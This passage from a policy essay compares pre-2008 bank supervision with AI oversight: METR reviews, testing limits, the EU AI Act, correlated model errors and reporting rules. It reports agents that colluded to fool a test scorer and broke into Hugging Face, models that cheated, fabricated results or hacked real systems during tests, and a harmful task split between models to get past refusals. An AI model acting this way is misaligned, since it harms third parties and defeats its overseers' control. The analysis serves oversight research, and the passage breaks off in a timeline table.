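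In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that put the risk from automated research at "very low". That conclusion relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions of a kind that METR's earlier research had shown people find hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. In METR's view, the argument ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

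METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests pointed the same way and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. In METR's view, then, Anthropic had reached the right answer by an inadequate method, like a bank whose flawed model produced an acceptable figure in a quiet year. Such a bank would have had no reason to fix its model.

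METR's review went deeper in some ways than the checks on banks' models. The conditions in the Basel rule mostly concerned staff and organisation, while METR examined the argument itself, with access to non-public material. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted version of another Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. After each review, METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

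METR's review of the research section came out on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and after it had released the next version. An outside review that takes three months will often cover a model that the developer is already replacing.

### What banks could check every day

Banks could backtest their value-at-risk (VaR) estimates against each day's losses. AI developers cannot check and adjust their estimates this way for the harms they fear most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, because nobody can count how often they happen.

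Testing in advance can only partly replace such a record. If each trial has a chance *p* of serious failure, then the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model passes *n* trials without a serious failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 such trials, the limit is about one in 1,000, so a million uses could still bring a thousand serious failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million failure-free trials that closely resemble real use.

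The banks' advantage was smaller than it looks, however, because they could learn little about a crash from daily losses. Developers do have a comparable record for minor failures. In August, a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents working on Anthropic's research and engineering and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Trends in that number could reveal a worsening model, just as frequent small losses could reveal a poor VaR model, but they would not show how bad the worst case might be. The count also leaves out failures the monitor does not detect, and may include some harmless decisions.

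A bank could not cause a market crash to see how much it would lose, but an AI developer can make a copy of its model with reduced safety training and ask it to do something dangerous in a simulation. Anthropic did this with Opus 5.5 to see how well it could plan and run a covert influence campaign, and found it slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Tests of ability are therefore more trustworthy than tests of behaviour, because a copy that tries its best shows roughly what someone misusing the model could get from it. These tests fail if the copy deliberately underperforms or if the testers do not know how to get the best out of it.

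### When developers rate the risk upward

AI developers have sometimes read the evidence cautiously, whereas banks choosing a VaR model took the lowest estimate of risk that the evidence allowed. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection because it could not rule out that the model needed it. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests that its filters blocked.

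Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also records an increase, from "very low" to "low", in the company's rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. The company raised the rating after real incidents, which is more like raising a bank's capital requirement after losses have started than taking a precaution.

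AI developers have more mixed motives than banks did. Banks had no wish to advertise a high VaR, but AI developers sell their models' abilities, and a model that is dangerously good at finding software flaws is also good at fixing them. A public mistake about a weapon would also hurt a developer far more than a cautious label would. Wanting a low score can even lead a developer to build a less dangerous model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, so the model's lower score partly reflected a real lack of skill. An outside tester could check this by training a copy on such tasks and seeing how quickly it gained the skill.

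Caution is easier, however, when it affects few customers, as with a filter on biology questions. In February, Anthropic could no longer use tests to rule out the higher level for Opus 4.6 and relied on its staff's opinions instead. That decision concerned a much more expensive set of protections. The examples show that some developers will err on the side of safety, but not that they would do so when a rival is about to release a better model.

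### Outside testers and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute has its own technical staff and does not depend on developers for money, so it resembles a supervisor more than METR does. But developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to stop a release.

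Outside evaluators can depend on the companies they judge, as credit rating agencies depended on the sellers whose securities they graded. METR tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but it needs each developer's permission to test an unreleased model and is likely to want to be invited again. Developers can also choose which evaluators to invite.

METR disclosed in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The two sides informally understood that the approval was only to protect confidential information, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

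Outside testing has nonetheless become more regular. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2 again included a report from METR.

### Which remedies for banks would work for AI

After 2008, regulators ran more stress tests of their own instead of letting banks choose the scenarios. The EU's AI Act of 2024 moves in this direction by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, and by allowing the European Commission to carry out its own evaluations. Anthropic has made a narrower proposal. It thinks other developers could reproduce its automation index, with third parties validating the results (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

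Common tests would show whether two developers mean the same thing by "low," but they become less useful over time. A bank cannot change how a bond behaves by studying last year's stress test, but a model can learn the answers if the test questions get into its training data. Within a year or two, the best models also become too capable for a fixed set of tasks to measure. An authority would have to keep its tests secret and constantly write new ones, which requires skilled staff whom developers also want to hire. METR already uses the same tasks on several companies' models, and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how soon such a measure can stop working.

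Independent validation has wide support in principle. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers, but the governor vetoed it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it planned to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency rules alone are no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. A company that already pays for safeguards has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too, though that does not make the argument wrong.

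To do for AI what a bank supervisor was meant to do for banks, a validator would need the right to demand access, to test the developer's reasoning as well as its model, and to publish without permission. It would also need the power to require stronger safeguards when it disagreed with the developer. METR has sometimes been given access by invitation, but it has never had the power to require safeguards. Supervisors who could reject a bank's model still failed to challenge it, so a validator would also need people willing to use its legal powers.

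Turner's leverage limit set a minimum level of capital that did not depend on any estimate of risk. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule, which presumes that a model belongs to the most demanding class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, even if every test suggests that the model is harmless. Like a leverage limit, this threshold is crude. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below it. Developers can also argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class.

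Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023), in *AI Control*, proposed a different kind of minimum, with safeguards designed on the assumption that a capable model might be trying to get round them. In their experiments, a weaker but trusted model screened code written by a stronger one, and people inspected a small number of the most suspicious pieces. A developer that works this way does not have to rely on a test that found the model well behaved. Anthropic's monitoring of its research agents has some of the same features. Every action passes through a monitor, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50.

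Such a minimum would matter most when the tests look reassuring, just as a leverage limit matters most when VaR is low. Requiring monitoring and protection against theft would add little for a model that tests had shown to be dangerous, because its developer would have to provide them anyway. It would add most for a model that scored well because it had recognised that it was being tested. The requirement would also burden developers of harmless models, and somebody would still have to test whether the monitoring works.

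## What testing one AI model at a time can miss

Better tests and minimum safeguards would still apply to one model at a time. In the earlier fire-sale example, ten banks each ended up with acceptable figures after selling most of their assets. Similarly, AI models might each pass their own tests and still do harm together.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act borrows the term "systemic risk" from finance but gives it a different meaning. In finance, systemic risk is a property of the whole system and can't be found in any single bank's accounts. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official copy of the Act's definitions, defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread through the products that other companies build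 on the model, and it must either affect the EU market through the model's reach or threaten something like public health or safety.

The introductory text of the EU AI Act says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). The Act therefore classifies models one by one (European Commission, *Article 51*).

A risk can be systemic in one sense but not the other. Suppose a hundred hospitals use twenty modest models to summarise patients' records, and all twenty tend to leave out the same warning sign. All the hospitals would then make the same mistake. A bank supervisor looking for common exposures would call this systemic, even though none of the models comes close to the most advanced ones. By contrast, the AI Act's definition can cover a single, extremely capable model that has only a few customers but could help one of them to build a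 weapon, even if it has no connection to any other model.

The Act does account for how a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it, much as trouble at one bank reaches its creditors. But the definition starts from one model and its capabilities, so a regulator could apply it correctly without looking at several models together.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task step by step using software tools, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The most detailed outside account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI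 safety organisation.

On 7 July OpenAI began a test of hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. The test's designers estimate that they accidentally made 30% to 40% of its tasks impossible to complete in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found traces of other agents in a shared internal system, and on 8 July one left a message there asking for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

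Their common aim was to fool the program that scored the test. They had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check their methods. OpenAI had set up no such check. Some agents began assigning work to others, and one issued roughly a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. On 11 July an agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers, where the group hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and roughly 700 joined in all.

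Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the others. Most of the main coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some experiments, for instance, required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. But the group never managed to fool the scorer, and METR cautioned that it would need more experiments to know how difficult the milestones were.

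An invented example shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and a single agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each of them. An agent working alone completes the attack about once in a billion attempts, so a tester who runs 1,000 isolated copies will almost certainly see no success. Now suppose that 1,200 agents share whatever any of them finds. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is

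1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and the chance that the group makes all three is about 34%. The model is the same in both cases. Real copies of one model would often try the same things, so the true advantage of a group would be smaller.

The closest counterpart in banking is contagion, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. But banks spread trouble by trying to protect themselves, selling assets or refusing to lend, while the agents did damage by helping one another. Developers cannot simply train models not to cooperate, because many useful jobs need agents that work well together. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain what happened, though METR did not investigate this.

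### Was it a failure of one model or of many?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to the research model and acknowledged that the models' actions had been misaligned with the goals of their tasks. So this was hardly a case of several different models becoming dangerous in combination.

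A model can also cheat when it acts alone. METR had already caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in its June tests. By the aftermath of the attack, it had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents had gone against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The failure of OpenAI's first fix is further evidence that the cause lay partly in the model. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. Early in July, their heavy use of the shared system caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were exchanging messages again. Other warnings had also gone unheeded, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs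 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Yet testing one copy at a time would have missed much of the danger. Such a test can show that a model cheats, but not what it does when another copy gives it stolen access or asks it to join an attack. Because the failure arose between copies of the same model, the developer could have looked for it by testing copies together. The case is therefore good evidence for testing groups of agents, but much weaker evidence that different models, each safe alone, become dangerous together.

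The research model had not passed a release assessment either. It was an internal model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. An assessment done only at release would not have covered the model, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market.

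METR had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. It noticed no deliberate deception by the analysing agents but could not rule it out. METR also could not test how far a single copy of the research model would have got, because OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident.

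Research on misuse provides better evidence about different models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than 40 researchers, warns that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities that no member has. It cites a 2024 study by Erik Jones and others, which showed that a person could divide a harmful job between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that does not. The strong model does the difficult parts that look innocent, and the weak one does the rest. The two models together succeeded far more often than either did alone, so a developer could test each model competently and still miss the risk.

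### Models that make the same mistakes

Adding a model from another company helps a user avoid the first model's errors only if the two make different mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that wrong answers were correlated across language models, and Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a larger scale. Using multiple-choice questions that many models had answered, they counted how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

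| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, but accuracy had a larger effect. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The researchers' fitted equation implies about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer adds about 2 percentage points. A customer who buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than one who buys two mediocre models.

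One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An examiner who tested each model separately would have found two products with ordinary error rates, just as an examiner at one bank before 2008 would have found a modest holding of mortgage securities.

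Random guessing is a low standard, however, because some wrong answers are tempting to people as well. The questions also come from a widely used set, and other researchers have found errors in its answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with the most accurate models. This objection is weaker for a third data set, in which twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. Their differences from human ratings were also correlated, though such ratings are subjective.

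Shared errors matter for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often strongest for models from its own company. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, both will miss one in 200. The same arithmetic applied to the CDOs whose parts all depended on American house prices. Kim and colleagues measured wrong answers on knowledge tests, so their results show that monitors could miss the same harmful actions, but not how often they would.

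### Four developers and one testing contractor

AI developers can also share a supplier. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes the start-up Irregular as trusted by leading developers to evaluate their models. Irregular gave the models hacking exercises and told them that the targets were simulated and cut off from the internet. Because of a mistake in the set-up, the models could reach the internet, and some of them broke into real systems. The incidents became public one at a time (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*; Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

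| Developer | Date it became public in 2026 | What the models broke into |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | In one test, a real website with the same name as the fictional target |
| Meta | 5 August | An outside company's online service |
| Google | 18 September | Systems of three companies |

These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke out of their test environment. Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular informed the other developers in late July, so Google heard of its cases about two months after they happened in May.

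To someone following one developer, each disclosure looked like a model getting out of control. Constantin pointed out that four companies losing control of four models would tell us something about what models can do, while one faulty test environment is a problem of supplier management. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular also traced all the disclosures to one evaluation scenario and said it had fixed the problem before the first of them. But The Record noted that Irregular gave no total number of incidents, and that its post linked internet access to "many different incidents by multiple organizations". A single cause is well supported for the four disclosures, but not for every incident that may have occurred.

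The models' own behaviour still mattered. Google's head of security engineering said its model had stopped in all three cases, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. The mistake exposed models from four companies to the same situation, which offers a way to compare how they behave when a supposed simulation is real, but a proper comparison would require records from all four companies.

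Investment banks had a similar dependence on JP Morgan and BNY Mellon, which handled their overnight borrowing. A fault at either one could have hurt several firms at once, however well each managed its own affairs. A shared tester's mistakes can also affect the evidence that developers use to judge safety. If a contractor's exercise made dangerous models look harmless, several system cards could contain the same false reassurance, just as investors across the world relied on the same few agencies' ratings. Irregular's mistake came to light because models did something visible with it, whereas an exercise that was too hard would leave no such trace.

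### Small harms that add up

Harm can also build up from uses that look acceptable one by one. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors that are tolerable in isolation could compound when agents pass work to one another. Suppose fifty agents handle a document in turn, and each introduces a serious mistake 1% of the time, so each would pass a test that required 99% accuracy. If nobody corrects the mistakes, about 40% of the finished documents will contain at least one.

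In a more realistic example, Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market in which up to 20 firms filled the same kind of job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its ranking. Each firm therefore rejects three quarters of applicants, but the share rejected by all the firms depends on how similar their rankings are.

| How 20 firms rank applicants | Rejected by any one firm | Rejected by all 20 |
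|---|---|---|
| At random | 75% | 0.3% |
| Each with a language model chosen at random | 75% | About 20% |
| All with the same model and identical rankings | 75% | 75% |

The first and last rows follow from the rules of the simulation. A regulator who examined any one firm would find the same rejection rate in every row. Good recruiters should agree about applicants who lack the skills for the job, so some overlap is desirable and the 20% does not measure unfairness. But if the models all wrongly reject the same applicants, those people have nowhere else to apply.

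Credit growth before 2008 built up in a similar way. A bank could make slightly more home loans each year and still meet its own lending standards, while all banks together pushed up the house prices those standards relied on. Supervisors could at least add up the loans, whereas a developer's safety framework applies a threshold to one model at a time. A hundred models that each stay just below the threshold may do more harm in total than one that crosses it.

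The evidence that AI harms accumulate is thinner than the evidence on shared errors or on agents acting together. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that systems of many advanced agents were still relatively rare, and much of their case therefore rested on theory, simulations and older technologies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published the same year, Jan Kulveit, one of Hammond's co-authors, and others argued that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI took over more of the work that gives them a say, without any single system attacking anyone. Their argument concerns where present trends might lead, and it would be hard to test before the process was well advanced.

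### Where banks and AI models differ

Banks passed losses to one another largely through the prices of assets they all held. AI models have no such link. If one company's model gives a bad answer, a rival's model does not get worse, and no rule obliges the rival to react. One model's failure is therefore less likely to cause a sudden collapse of the whole system, as happened in October 2008.

The exception is AI agents that trade in markets. Hammond and colleagues report that some already trade with millions of dollars. An early example involved ordinary trading programs. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, after one automated program sold futures contracts very quickly. Andrei Kirilenko and others, in a study the survey cites, found that the fastest automated traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Testing any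 one of these fast traders' programs on an ordinary day would have shown roughly what it did in the crash.

AI risks also lack a common unit of measurement. Capital and losses are sums of money, so a supervisor can add up twenty banks' holdings of one security and estimate what a fall in its price would cost them. Nobody can add a score on a virology test to a score on a hacking test, or work out from two models' separate results how much danger they present together. Assessors could count the agents running, or the companies that depend on one supplier, but those counts would measure exposure, not harm.

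A single AI model can also be much more dangerous than a single ordinary bank. A model that could guide an unskilled person to a biological weapon would be dangerous even if no other model existed. Turner's judgement that the lack of a system-wide view mattered far more than failures in supervising individual firms therefore doesn't automatically apply to AI. Testing each model is still necessary, and an authority with little money should probably do that first.

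Developers have one advantage over bank supervisors because they can withdraw a model quickly. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. A supervisor who closes a bank imposes losses on its creditors and may frighten those of other banks. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on would also do damage, so the advantage shrinks as more businesses depend on a model.

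Hammond and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities in groups and checking how well such tests match real use. Testers could not try every combination, since thirty models make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, even before varying the number of copies or the task. They could sensibly start with many copies of the same model, since developers already run models that way, and then pair each model with those it is most likely to interact with. Such tests carry their own risk, because the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins at Irregular's targets both happened during tests. Testing a thousand agents together will require stronger isolation than OpenAI had for agents that were not supposed to interact at all.

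## Whether AI oversight repeats the gaps between agencies and in data

Testing different companies' models together would require access to all of them. Developers do not show rivals their unreleased models, so a public authority or an outside evaluator that several developers trust would have to run the tests. By December 2026 several authorities had some responsibility for AI, but most of their rules directed them to examine one model, company or incident at a time.

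### The EU AI Office and its powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the widest powers. It oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself and require changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act's *Article 93*, as published by the Commission, also allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

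Supervisors before 2008 often left their powers unused, but the AI Office began using its own within weeks of gaining them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the developers. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews story. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

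The AI Office is small for this work. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), while one American agency used to keep more than 30 people at Citibank alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can also appoint independent experts to help with evaluations, under rules that took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

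More importantly, the Act may not cover the incidents at all, because it exempts models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources also argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

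The Act's wording gives this second argument some support. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. But OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Commission's case looks stronger for the few agents that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

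Before 2008, banks moved risk into off-balance-sheet companies partly because the rules there were lighter. AI developers have a better reason to keep models in testing, because models should be tested before release. But supervisors face a similar problem in both cases, since some of the most dangerous activity happens outside the part of the business that the rules were written for.

### What other authorities examine

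California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers this activity more directly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new model before releasing it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which absorbed New York's insurance regulator in 2011, three years after AIG's rescue.

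The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. The SEC's programme for investment banks was also voluntary, but it let the agency inspect the firms and set their capital requirements.

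The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test individual models with the developers' permission. Their staff see several companies' models, so they are well placed to notice a weakness that the models share. Like the Bank of England's staff before 2008, they can see dangers but cannot act on them. Their position is weaker than the Bank's, because the FSA had legal power over the banks and no British agency has comparable power over AI developers. Regulators of fields such as medicine or finance can act only on the products and firms in their own field.

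| Authority or rule | What it examines | What it can compel | Duty to assess the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A general-purpose model and its developer | Documents, access, safeguards, withdrawal from the EU market | No explicit duty |
| National authorities in the EU | Mostly a single AI product | Changes to the product, or its withdrawal | None |
| California and, from 2027, New York | A large developer's framework, its models and its incidents | Publication and reporting, with fines | None |
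| White House accord | A company's internal controls | Nothing | None |
| UK and US testing institutes | One model at a time, with permission | Nothing | None |
| Financial authorities | AI in financial firms | Information and changes from those firms | For finance only |

Enforcement of the AI Act is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. For the rules on banned practices and on telling people that they are dealing with AI, the AI Office covers products that a developer builds on its own model, and national authorities cover most others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Suppose ten companies, each in a different EU country, build chatbots on the same American model, and all the chatbots mislead customers in the same way. The AI Office would be responsible for the model, and ten national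 authorities for the chatbots. The AI Office has opened a channel for companies to complain about the developer of a model they build on, so it could connect the cases if several of the ten companies used it.

### Whose job it is to look at several models together

The EU has come closest to giving someone the job of watching AI as a whole. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a group of 60 independent experts whose tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. The Commission sought experts in several areas, including risks that emerge unexpectedly.

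But the panel may issue a formal alert only if it suspects that "a general-purpose AI model poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model belongs in the Act's most demanding class (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). A simple majority must approve the alert, which must include the provider's contact details, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. If the panel thought that agents from five developers had become dangerous in combination, it would have to show that at least one of the five models posed a concrete risk.

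De Larosière and colleagues wanted a council that could warn about any danger to the financial system, such as a rise in lending across many banks, without accusing a particular bank. Such a warning is easier to issue early, before anyone has proof against any one firm.

The panel can still advise the AI Office informally. On 9 October, it held a special meeting about models that had got out of their developers' control, where the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and outside testers. In November, the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In both cases, officials looked across companies, but they did so voluntarily and after the incidents.

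The European arrangement is therefore better than Britain's in 2007, when the Bank of England and the FSA each did part of the work and no one was responsible for the task in between. The AI Office can both analyse the risks and act on them. But it can order extra safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, a term that the Act ties to the capabilities of general-purpose models. Bank supervisors can make all banks hold more capital when lending grows too fast, even if every bank looks sound. The AI Office has no equally direct way to require more of every developer when the number of agents grows. The Commission could lower the training computation threshold for the most demanding class of models, but this would bring in smaller models and change nothing for the largest.

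The hiring example in the last section would fall into the same gap. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU's stricter rules will cover recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. An authority could then check whether each of 20 employers' tools was accurate and fair, but it would have no duty to find out how many people all 20 had rejected.

Another part of the Act could produce some of the missing figures. Certain users of high-risk AI, mainly public bodies, companies that provide public services, lenders and some insurers, will have to assess its effect on people's rights and send the results to a national authority. If the common template the Commission is preparing identifies the underlying model consistently, an authority could count how many welfare offices rely on the same one. Ordinary private employers do not have to make this assessment.

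Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. According to Uuk, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders in November to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities for the G20 but cannot compel them.

### What developers must report after an incident

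Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines that start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have longer for most other kinds of harm.

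The deadlines are clear, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* noted that the Code left the criteria for reporting open. The deadlines therefore apply only once a developer has decided that an incident is serious enough to report. The Commission tries to make reporting easier by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Before 2008, American bank supervisors worried that banks would be less open with the Fed if it shared their disclosures with the SEC. AI developers may likewise be less open with the AI Office, because it can fine them as well as receive their reports.

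California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. Developers must report one to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under another category, such as the one for models that deceive their developers to get round controls. California's definition of a catastrophic risk also refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. A thousand incidents of $2 million each would not meet that definition, although they would cause $2 billion of damage in total.

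From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of its reports with the companies' names removed. The AI Office and New York will each have their own set of reports. None of the three laws requires the authorities to combine them.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests show how much depends on the details in each report. An authority with reports from all four developers could have spotted the shared contractor in minutes if the form required the name of whoever ran the test. With only the developer and model listed, it would have seen four unrelated failures. The company codes that financial regulators introduced after the crisis address the same problem.

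### The OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The website gives researchers statistics, not patients' records. Nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament document the aftermath, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists the dates in Australian time.

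| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 9 |

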